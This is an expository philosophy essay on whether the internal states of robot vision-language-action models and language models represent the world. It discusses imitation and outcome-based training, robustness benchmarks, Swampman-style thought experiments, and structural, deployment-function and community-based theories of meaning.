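In imitation learning, a person usually steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then reduces the difference between the model's predicted movements and the person's. Suppose a cup stands 10 cm to the right of the gripper, the demonstrator moves the gripper 10 cm, and the model predicts 8 cm. The squared error is 4, whether the demonstrator then lifts the cup or knocks it over. If the demonstrator had moved the gripper only 8 cm and missed the cup, the error would have been zero.

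So imitation resembles the packing shed where the unit learned to match the clerk's labels. But a demonstrator's movements depend on the cup much more closely than the labels depended on the bananas. When the cup is in a new place, the demonstrator looks at it and moves the gripper there. The cup's position then explains both the camera image and the recorded movement, so training can keep an internal state because it carries information about where the cup is. This argument is stronger here than it was for CLIP, because the demonstrator has to move the gripper to where the cup is, while a caption can describe a dog's location only vaguely.

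The outcome of the demonstration usually matters too, because developers prefer to train on demonstrations that went well. The simplest form of reinforcement learning changes the weights by

reward × the change that would make the movement more probable

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed attempts don't change the weights, and the rule amounts to imitating successful attempts. A developer who discards every recording in which the cup fell is therefore applying an outcome reward to someone else's movements. The resulting weights depend partly on what happened to real cups.

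The recordings show the results of the demonstrator's actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe internal states that training keeps because they help the system choose actions that change the world in the right way. A model trained only by imitation chose no actions during training and may have learned only from recordings. If it later drifts 2 cm from the path a demonstrator would have taken, the camera shows it a scene unlike those in the recordings, and its next movement is likely to be worse. These errors accumulate, and further training on the same recordings does little to correct them.

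Imitation training alone can therefore give one of the model's internal states the function of tracking where a cup is. There is much less reason to think any state has the function of tracking the results of the robot's own mistakes, because those mistakes never affected the model's weights.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a robot on its own successes and failures at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large number of points at the end. As in SayCan, there is a separate value function, which here learns to predict how many points the robot will still lose. Training then calculates the advantage of each movement:

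advantage = points over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt will take another 100 steps, a value of −100. Fifty steps later, it predicts only 30 more. The advantage is −50 + (−30) − (−100) = 20, so the robot did better than predicted. If the shirt had slipped and the value function then predicted another 90 steps, the advantage would have been −50 + (−90) − (−100) = −40.

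Amin and colleagues add the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input, depending on whether a movement's advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. They then train the model to imitate *all* the attempts, instead of training it to make movements with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. When the robot is working, they can give the model the words "Advantage: positive".

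Suppose the robot has folded 100 shirts, 40 with the collar facing up, which is correct, and 60 with it facing down. A model trained to imitate these attempts without labels would minimize its loss by folding shirts collar up 40% of the time. With accurate labels, it would minimize its loss by folding them collar up after "positive" and collar down after "negative", so it would fold every shirt correctly if it were always given "positive". Amin and colleagues tested the method on a shirt laid out so that the robot often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When it folded varied laundry and made espresso, learning from its own attempts more than doubled the number of tasks it completed per hour.

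Training on both failed and successful folds fits Shea's definition of a learned function, which lets an action's bad consequences contribute to learning. It isn't selection in the sense of removing bad variants, because the failed folds stay in the training data. An internal state that distinguishes folds that leave the collar up from folds that leave it down helps the model predict which movements follow which label. The labels depend on how real shirts ended up after the robot's own movements, so the training couples perception, action and success in the way Coelho Mollo and Millière describe.

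People still play a part in the training because they judge the robot's attempts. If they had wanted the collar down, the same calculations would have produced a robot that folded it down. Their preference affects which result counts as success, but not whether a particular shirt met that standard. The raters are like the worker who bit into the bananas, although they can overlook a crooked collar.

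The line between imitation and outcome reward is less sharp in π0.7. Ai and colleagues trained it on successes and failures, including attempts that π\*0.6 had made while learning. People scored the quality of attempts from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes, and these labels became part of the input. When the robot is working, the labels are always set to a quality of 5 and no mistakes. π0.7 succeeded about as often as separate versions of π\*0.6 that had each practised one task, and it folded varied laundry and built boxes faster. It did worse when the researchers removed either the labels or the robots' own attempts from training. So outcomes helped shape the states of π0.7, although many of them resulted from another model's actions.

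### Does the language model learn from the robot?

A critic could accept all this and say that only the action expert has gained new content. Perhaps the backbone is still a language model with its old states, and the expert is a separate controller attached to it. Knowledge insulation, which Driess and colleagues introduced in 2025 and which both π\*0.6 and π0.7 use, seems at first to support this because it stops the action expert's errors from changing the backbone's weights.

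The reason for the block is that the expert starts with random weights. Take a model with two weights. The backbone computes *h* = *bx*, where *x* is 1 if the camera shows a cup ahead and *b* starts at 0.5. The expert computes the movement *ah*, where *a* happens to start at −1. If the demonstrator moved 1 cm forward, the expert's output of −0.5 is 1.5 too low. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent on half the squared error would change the backbone's weight by

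1.5 × *a* × *x* = 1.5 × (−1) × 1 = −1.5

This would change *b* from 0.5 to −1, reversing whatever the backbone had learned, only because the expert's weight started with the wrong sign. Knowledge insulation sets this change to zero, so training has to correct the expert's weight instead.

The backbone still learns from the same demonstration, because during training it also predicts the movement as tokens, as RT-2 did. Suppose it gives the token for "forward" a probability of σ(*h*), where σ is the banana unit's function. This is 0.62, which is 0.38 below the target of 1, so *b* rises to 0.88. Predicting these tokens in training is meant to shape the states that the expert reads. The robot doesn't need the tokens when it is working, because the expert produces the movements.

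Knowledge insulation is therefore very different from freezing the language model. Driess and colleagues write that blocking the expert's gradients makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions. When they froze the backbone and trained only the expert, the robot scored 0% at folding shirts. The frozen states may have contained some of the necessary information in a form the expert couldn't use, as with the vision-language models whose later layers didn't use what the image encoder supplied. Whether or not they did, training on actions changed the backbone in a way that mattered for the task.

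Training without the block did change the backbone, often for the worse. Driess and colleagues told a robot running π0, an earlier model trained without the block, to put a spoon in a bin. It picked up a piece of rubbish instead. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the model trained with the block to perform about as well. Mixing ordinary images and text into the training also helped robots follow instructions about objects new to them.

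On a teleosemantic theory, which states gain new content depends on which errors shaped them:

- **Backbone states that carry information about where a cup is or how to grip it** can gain new content, because training shaped them to predict the tokens for a demonstrator's movements. The expert then uses the same information to move the arm.
- **States inside the action expert** can also gain content, about the finer details of a movement.
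- **States about unrelated matters**, such as the capital of Australia, gain nothing from the robot. If they had content before, it came from the earlier training on text.

Some of a model's states draw on both its earlier training and its training on robot actions. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 handled unusual requests, such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", better than earlier models did. The model learned to reach for the spoon from robot data, but it probably learned the link between spoons and soup from text and images. If the robot training also included instructions that named a spoon, it may have reinforced the state the model had already learned by rewarding the model for using it to reach for the right object. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for this, saying that training on actions can reinforce a model's existing relations to the world as well as establish new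 ones.

In π\*0.6, the backbone also receives information about the outcome of an attempt. The label "Advantage: positive" comes before the movement tokens, so the backbone learns which movements go with success. But the label comes after the text describing the next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup", so the loss for that text doesn't depend on it. The success of the movement therefore gives no new function to a state that only helps produce this text.

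### Changing the instruction or moving the objects

Even if a theory implies that training could have selected a state for tracking a cup, experiments are needed to find out whether it did. Two research groups tested vision-language-action models on altered versions of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The standard test repeats the training tasks with only tiny changes to the objects' starting positions, so a model can score over 90% by replaying memorised movements.

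In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one thing at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the ten models they tested. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that also uses images from a camera on the robot's wrist. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT after further training with rewards for success.

| Model | Standard test | Reworded instruction | Objects added or moved | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose |
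|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT's 81.5% success rate with reworded instructions may not mean that it understood them. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, its success rate hardly changed on tasks that involved picking up one object. They then told models to pick up a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object.

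Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle had been. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was "xxx". Moving the object more than 0.2 simulator units reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero. The newer π0.5 still sometimes succeeded when the object was moved up to about 0.4 units.

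The demonstrations explain much of this. Suppose a scene contains both soup and sauce, but every demonstrator picks up the soup. A model can then predict the choice with zero loss while ignoring the instruction, so training does not favour a state that tracks the instruction. If half the demonstrators in the same scene pick up the soup and half the sauce, as instructed, a model that ignores the instruction can do no better than assign each a probability of 0.5, which gives an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training then favours a state that tracks which object the instruction names. Similarly, if the bottle is always in the same place, a memorised reach predicts the demonstrator's movement as well as an estimate of the bottle's position would.

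Rewarding the outcome does not remove this problem. RIPT-VLA received rewards for success but did no better than OpenVLA-OFT on any of the four changes in the table. A robot that repeats a memorised reach still earns the full reward if the bottle is in its usual place. For these features, variety in the training cases seems to matter more than whether training rewards copying the demonstrator's movement or achieving the result. Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that success in the world can supply a standard of correctness, but rewarding success selects for tracking an object only if the robot would fail without tracking it.

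The models did make some use of visual input. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero. With only the wrist camera working, three models succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. For several models, including π0, adding extra objects to the scene made little difference, but moving the target reduced their success much more. They had evidently learned to respond to some visual features of the target or its surroundings, but not to find the target reliably in a new place.

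More recent models are much more robust. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus with no extra training for the altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a model that scored 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 percentage points above π0.5. It succeeded 96.2% of the time when the arm started in a new pose, compared with 6.6% for π0. Moved cameras and large rearrangements of objects remained harder. So the failures of 2025 did not reflect a limit on what training on actions can teach, although *RoboSeed* cautions that its scores don't show that a model understands every variation in language.

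The best way to test whether a model uses an instruction is to give it one that contradicts what it was trained to do. Ai and colleagues note that if robots always do the same thing in a given scene, a model will often ignore its instructions there. In their data, robots clear tables by putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. They told π0.7 to do the reverse and report that it can follow such instructions, which a model repeating a memorised routine would not do.

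It is harder to tell whether a model has combined old skills in a new way. With step-by-step spoken guidance, π0.7 put a sweet potato into an air fryer, which Ai and colleagues present as a new task. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the training data included a different robot opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. For the theory of content, whether a general rule for finding the drawer guided the arm matters more than whether the whole task was new. Moving the air fryer would be a better test for such a rule than changing the food.

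Even a test like that would leave more than one explanation for a failure. A robot that grasps at air may have a state whose function is to track the bottle's position, and that state is wrong because the bottle has gone. Or it may only be following a memorised path triggered by the look of the scene. Only the first would be misrepresentation, because in the second no state has the function of tracking the bottle's position. Researchers could distinguish the two with an intervention like the one Li and colleagues made on Othello-GPT. If they changed the activations as if the bottle were 10 cm further left, a robot that relied on such a state would reach 10 cm further left, while one that followed a memorised path would still reach for the old place.

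## Should learning history decide, or present structure or use?

Two robots with identical weights would react identically to such an intervention, even if one had learned to track bottles and the other had its weights by chance. If learning history decides what a state represents, only the first robot has a state about the bottle. The verdicts on CLIP, SayCan and models trained on robot actions all depend on this result, which many people find hard to accept.

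### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning it into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and returns their greetings in English. Neither evolution nor learning shaped its brain, so a historical theory of content implies that its brain states are not about the house, the friends or anything else.

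Swampman's heart raises the same problem, because it pumps blood as well as anyone's. Ramana, a participant in the online discussion *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, argues that denying such a heart the function of pumping would miss the point of caring about functions.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, describes a reply by the philosopher David Papineau. He treats teleosemantics as a scientific claim about the actual world, like the claim that water is H₂O. A creature that will never exist doesn't refute a theory of how actual brains represent things, just as imagining a different chemical that behaves exactly like water doesn't refute the chemistry.

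This reply is harder to defend for neural networks, because very small ones can have lucky duplicates in practice. The banana unit learned a weight of 0.88 from two yellow, ripe bananas. If a programmer draws starting weights at random between −1 and 1 and rounds them to two decimal places, about one unit in 200 will start at 0.88 and respond to every banana just as the trained unit does. To maintain his defence, Papineau would then have to claim that any network small enough to have such a duplicate is too simple to represent anything.

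### Two lucky language models

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss two versions of Swampman for language models. In the first, which they call Swamp LLM, a programmer fills a new model with random weights that, by an extraordinary coincidence, exactly match those of another model that has been through both pre-training and post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the duplicate's states are not about anything, because the states have no causal or informational relations to the world when they first appear, and they have no functions.

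The first reason is doubtful once people start using the duplicate. Its states would then correlate with the capitals of the countries people ask about, just as the trained model's do, and Shea's basic definition of information requires only such a correlation. But the duplicate's correlation would lack an explanation, since nobody's writing about Australia shaped its weights.

The case against the duplicate therefore rests mainly on its lack of functions. Suppose both models output the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney." If training rewarded the first model for true answers, this output is an error by the standard of that training. The duplicate has no such standard, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. The sentence is still false in English, but it would also be false if ants had traced it in the sand.

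In the second version, Lucky Pre-Training, a model learns only to predict text but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that also went through post-training. The lucky model has a learning history, so it has whatever content pre-training can supply. But states that get their content from preference training in the post-trained model have none in the lucky one. If pre-training gives content only in narrow domains such as board games, both models could represent a game position while only the post-trained model represented Canberra.

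Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even a brief period of training would start to give Swamp LLM content. For example, if the lucky banana unit trains on one yellow, ripe banana, its weight rises from 0.88 to about 1.17, so luck explains most of the weight and learning explains the rest. The theory sets no minimum for how much learning has to explain. Training a large duplicate on capital cities also might not change the states that help it answer questions about uranium. Those states would work just as well as the ones for capitals but represent nothing.

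The duplicate might not need further training to acquire some content. It could do so in its first conversation if feedback within a prompt can select states, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly suggests that Swampman's brain would begin to correct its own thoughts as soon as he looked around.

### Copies and unchanged weights

Other cases need much less luck. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that fine-tuning might leave a model's weights unchanged because the model is already as good as fine-tuning could make it. On the view he is criticising, the model could still gain reference from the fine-tuning. He adds that developers constantly copy and back up models, so on this view some copies would have meaning and others would not, depending on how people had copied them.

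Training with automatic checks can produce the case Søgaard describes. If every program a model writes passes its tests, each reward equals the average, so the weights do not change. Direct preference optimisation would still change the weights, because even a model that already favours the right answers starts with some loss to reduce.

The objection's copying case is easier to answer than its case of the model that passed its tests. A copied model has its weights because of how the original was trained, so it can inherit the original's content, much as a photocopy of a map of Paris is still a map of Paris. For the model that passed its tests, a defender can say that failing would have changed its weights, so passing is part of why its states persist. That fits Shea's theory, in which contributing to persistence can create a function. But this reply also means that a model can gain new content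 from a test that changed nothing inside it.

Two things can behave identically and still differ in kind because of their histories. A perfect forgery of a banknote buys the same groceries as a real one, but only the real one is money, because of where it came from. Making content depend on history is harder to accept, though, because people usually talk about what a state represents to explain what a system does. Swamp LLM answers questions as well as the trained model does, so the explanation of how it arrives at an answer can't depend on content that only the trained model has.

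Ignoring history also creates a problem. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* points out that somewhere in the universe, randomly moving gas will at some moment form the pattern "1+1=2". If an accidental fit with the facts is enough for meaning, that pattern is a true statement of arithmetic. James Diacoumis, a reader of the post, proposes a way to attribute meaning to Swampman's states but not to the gas. One part of Swampman's brain produces a state and another part uses it to guide action, while nothing in the gas plays these roles.

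But if only present roles count, Kanizsa's triangle is a problem again, because nothing in those roles makes Swampman's response to the missing edges a mistake. A theory that doesn't rely on learning history needs another standard for error.

### Matching relations

Structural theories start from a match between relations inside a system and relations in the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes such a match as a mapping between internal states and outside things that preserves a pattern of relations. In a rat's brain, for example, certain cells are each most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to have strong connections, so the connections mirror the layout of the places. Several models of route planning suggest that the brain uses these connections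 to find the shortest path.

Text-only models contain matches of this kind. Williams describes work by Abdou and colleagues, who compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models with a standard map of how people perceive colours. The match was modest but better than chance, with similar colours producing similar activations. Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models' activations for events lie roughly in date order along certain directions, and found a similar pattern for the locations of places.

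Williams cautions that a match by itself means very little. If three states lie in order along a line, they match any three things that differ in height, age or price. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore also requires that later processing respond to the relations between the states, and that the match help explain why the system succeeds at its task.

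Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence on the first condition. They found that language models answer certain questions by adding one vector to another. When the researchers added the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" in other cases, it also turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases, so it is only part of the mechanism, but the finding suggests that some relations between vectors affect the model's answers.

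The second condition requires a standard of success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital but correctly predicts what most people would write. The model's structure is the same whichever standard we apply, so Williams uses training history to choose between them. After pre-training alone, the model's task is to predict text. If people have also rated its answers for truth, its task can be to give true answers.

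Williams's 2025 structural theory still depends on learning history to determine what counts as an error. It implies that Swamp LLM represents nothing until some process has given it a task. Williams also agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a text-only model could represent things in the world. For example, a model trained only to predict text might imitate someone who is bad at geography by working out the true capital and then giving a wrong one. It would then be using a match between its states and real countries. Image input isn't enough on this theory, because a model may not use the match between its states and what the images show. A robot body, as in Williams's example of SayCan, gives a system tasks that involve real objects, but it doesn't guarantee that the language model's states match those objects or that the match helps with the tasks.

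### When word vectors and image vectors have the same arrangement

Søgaard relies more heavily on structure. He cites evidence that networks trained separately on text and on images arrange their vectors in very similar ways, even though neither network has seen the other's data. An invented example with two numbers per vector shows why this might matter for reference:

| | Vector from text | Vector from photographs |
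|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Wolf | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| Teapot | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |

The distances between the vectors are the same in both columns, although no word's vector equals the vector of its photographs. Dog and wolf are 1 apart, dog and teapot about 3.2, and wolf and teapot about 4.1. A computer could pair the photographs with the words without any labels, because only one pairing preserves these distances. It could also work out that turning a text vector by 90 degrees, from (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), gives the vector of the matching photographs, and then use this rule to find photographs for a new word.

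Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries from two language models' vectors without being given any translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words, so he concludes that they must have learned more. He calls the result "weak" referential semantics, which relates words to some other representation of the world, whereas strong referential semantics would relate words to the world itself.

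The argument doesn't establish strong reference because the match, like sensorimotor grounding, only links representations to each other. The best explanation of the match is probably that real dogs are more like wolves than like teapots, which affects both what people write and what their cameras record. If so, the match is good evidence that each network carries information about animals, but on teleosemantics that is only the first of three conditions for representation.

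The main objection in Eichholtz's *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* is that the match is a form of resemblance, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The invented numbers illustrate why it isn't sufficient. If a shop plotted three teas by strength and price, and the distances between them happened to be 1, 3.2 and 4.1, the word vectors would match the teas as well as they match the animals and the teapot, but they would not be about tea. Such accidents are much less likely with thousands of words than with three. Even so, a good match would show only that two structures are alike, and resemblance is symmetric, so the photographs' vectors resemble the words' vectors just as much without being about words.

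Eichholtz also argues that aligned vectors lack the history that many theories require for representation, and that the methods of aligning them introduce what he calls "semantic contamination". The clearest example is when people tell the computer which words go with some of the pictures, because they are then supplying the connection that the method is meant to discover.

Søgaard prefers a mixed view, on which structure inside the model fixes what colour words refer to, while proper names refer through chains of use. On this view, a text-only model doesn't need images, because the arrangement of its vectors already matches that of an image encoder's, and an adapter between the two would use that existing match. A camera or a robot body wouldn't be enough by itself either. Søgaard requires a model of the world that covers a sizeable share of everyday concepts, so he denies that a water clock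 understands time.

### What people use a model for

By 2026, Williams had stopped relying on training history. Williams's conference paper *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, listed in the programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP 2026), proposes "deployment functions". On this view, a system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training rewarded only predicting text.

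A part of the system then gets its function from what it contributes. If a state helps a chatbot answer questions about Australia by carrying information about Australia, it has the function of carrying that information, even if the developers don't know the state exists. Williams compares this to Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracks. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but Williams holds that forming them was the minerals' function, because the plates helped the concrete do what the Romans used it for.

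On this theory, Swamp LLM would have content as soon as someone used it to answer questions. A trained model's content could also change without any change to its weights. The unit in the second packing shed learned to match the labels on crates. If the owner uses it to pick out ripe bananas, its output has the function of carrying information about ripeness. If an inspector later uses it to predict what the clerk will write, that function changes to carrying information about labels.

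The theory has different implications for images and robots than Coelho Mollo and Millière's view does. If someone uses CLIP to recognise objects, then calling the apple with the "iPod" label an iPod is a mistake, whatever CLIP's training rewarded. When Ahn and colleagues used PaLM to plan a robot's steps, they gave it a new purpose. Any state that served this purpose by carrying information about sponges would, without further training, have acquired the function of carrying that information. Images and bodies are still unnecessary, since people use text-only chatbots to get facts about the world. They are also insufficient, since a camera that nobody uses for anything gives a model's states no deployment function.

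Williams's main argument for the theory is that it suits what interpretability researchers do. They study a model's internal states to predict failures and to make the model serve people better, so they care about the tasks people use it for now. This is a good reason to judge success by present use, but less clearly a reason to treat history as irrelevant. Someone who knew that a unit had learned from labels would expect it to fail where labels and ripeness differ. But someone who knew the weights completely would predict the same failures without knowing the history.

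Deployment functions also make error hard to explain. Williams defines a state's function as what it does that contributes to the system's task. A state that never carried information about ripeness would never contribute by carrying it, so it would not have that function and could not fail at it. Error is possible only for a state that usually succeeds, and on the first day of use there is no record of success. Williams could appeal to what the state would usually do, but would then need to say which circumstances count, and users who want different things from one model may disagree about that.

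The more basic difficulty is that deployment functions come from people's intentions, which already have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière asked whether a model's states could have meaning that did not depend on an interpreter. Williams's answer is partly yes, since a state can have a function without anyone interpreting it or even knowing about it. But the model's states would lose their deployment functions if everyone stopped using it, while a frog's signals would keep their functions even if every biologist disappeared.

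### Words that belong to a community

The theories discussed so far concern states inside a model. A model's words might refer even if none of its states do, because the words belong to a public language. Grindrod takes this view of a model's words, while doubting that fine-tuning can give its states content. Mandelkern and Linzen defend a similar view.

The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal with the thing itself, and can recognise it and add new information to what the community associates with the name. Consumers pick up the name and the information from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we can still use it to talk about him. A text-only model would be a consumer of every name it uses.

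Ruth Millikan's theory of language leads to a similar result. She holds that words, like hearts, have functions because of their history. Speakers keep using a word, and hearers keep responding to it, because doing so benefits both. A word's past uses help explain why a language model produces it, since the model learned from those uses, but they play no part in explaining why ants trace the same word in the sand.

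History therefore matters here too, but the relevant history is how a community has used a word, rather than how a network came to have a state. The first time Swamp LLM produced "Aristotle" unprompted, the word would have no more connection to the philosopher than the marks in the sand. If a person typed the name and the model repeated it, the model might be continuing a chain of use, even though its weights arose by chance.

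On this view, cameras and bodies are not needed. They aren't enough either, because a camera-equipped robot that used no public words would have no place in any such chain. A camera or body could still change a system's role. A robot that recognises a particular bridge, inspects it and reports a new crack adds to what people associate with the bridge's name, so it might count as a producer.

Søgaard doubts that a purely external theory can explain the effect of a model's random starting weights. Two models trained on the same text from different starting weights have the same connection to the community, though they may differ internally. He also says it is unclear whether such a theory has to explain this. Its defenders have good reason to think it does not, since two people with very different ideas of Aristotle still refer to the same man.

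The larger limitation is that the theory explains what the output words refer to, but not whether the network's vectors represent anything. "Canberra" on the screen could refer to Canberra even if nothing in the network represented the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière want the outputs to get their meaning from the model's own states, but in this theory the meaning comes from public language.

### Meaning that requires intentions

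Other philosophers deny that even the words refer. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a word has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she thinks she sees the animal, but her listeners can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assume that she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, which suggests that her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about. If a model produced the same sentence with no intention, they argue, nothing would determine which kind of bat the sentence was about.

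Most sentences don't contain an ambiguous word like "bat", so Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to them. The same sounds or letters could follow many conventions. In Canadian English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, while in British English it may be about a car's storage space. They hold that a speaker's intention determines which convention applies, although the speaker can't intend just anything. In Toronto, Sita could not expect people to take "boot" as part of a car.

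The premise that models lack the necessary intentions is more open to dispute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend it partly by saying that a model trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to. The example of capital cities shows that this is false by Shea's definition. A model's vector for "bat" can also differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. If the difference affected what the model wrote next, it might do some of what Sita's intention does.

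Such a state would still not be an intention. An intention to communicate involves wanting a listener to recognise something, but a state can have content without any such desire, as in an edge detector. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could therefore be right about a model's outputs even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about its states. The two views conflict over whether states with content are enough to make outputs meaningful.

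A camera or robot arm would undermine the claim that a system has no information about what its words refer to, but it would not give the system the intentions that this view requires for meaning. A defender of the view could accept that a robot tracks a bat in the window and still deny that its sentence about the bat means anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn truths from a model's outputs, so the usefulness of those outputs doesn't count against their view.

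### What interpretability can settle

Looking inside a model can settle some of these disputes. Chen and colleagues, whose work Williams describes, used probes to find directions in two language models' activations that correspond to latitude and longitude. When they shifted the activations for a city such as Tokyo away from the values for its true location, the models became much worse at naming the country it is in. Shifting the activations towards the right values helped slightly. The models therefore seem to use the location information as well as contain it.

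This doesn't yet show that the match with real geography explains the models' success. Williams points out that both models had learned only to predict text, so the researchers should have measured how well the models predicted text, not how often they named the true country. The researchers also tested only one possible match. The models might have relied on how often place names appear together, and the shift might have disrupted that pattern too.

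Williams proposes a test of whether a model relies on the real pairs of countries and capitals or on the most frequent pairs of words. These can differ, since Australia probably appears with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust the arrangement of the model's vectors to fit the real pairs more closely, then adjust it to fit the frequent pairs instead. If the first change improved the model's predictions of text more than the second, this would be evidence that the model relied on the real capitals. For a chatbot trained to give true answers, the researchers would measure how true its answers were instead of how well it predicted text.

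Probes and interventions cannot show why training kept a state. The units in the two packing sheds ended with the same weight, so any such experiment would give the same result for both. Only the sheds' records could show which unit learned from labels. Likewise, only records could distinguish Swamp LLM from the model it duplicates.

Researchers with access to the training process can compare copies of a model saved at different stages to see when a state appeared and whether predictions improved at the same time. They can also retrain a model on altered data, which would distinguish the two sheds as the mislabelled crate did. With a large model, they could change the information about some countries in the training text, or which answers the raters reward, and see which internal states change as a result.

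Outside researchers can rarely examine the learning history of commercial chatbots. Xu and colleagues disagree with Hauptman and colleagues about whether GPT-4 was trained on images. If learning history decides what GPT-4's states represent, part of the evidence is in OpenAI's training records.
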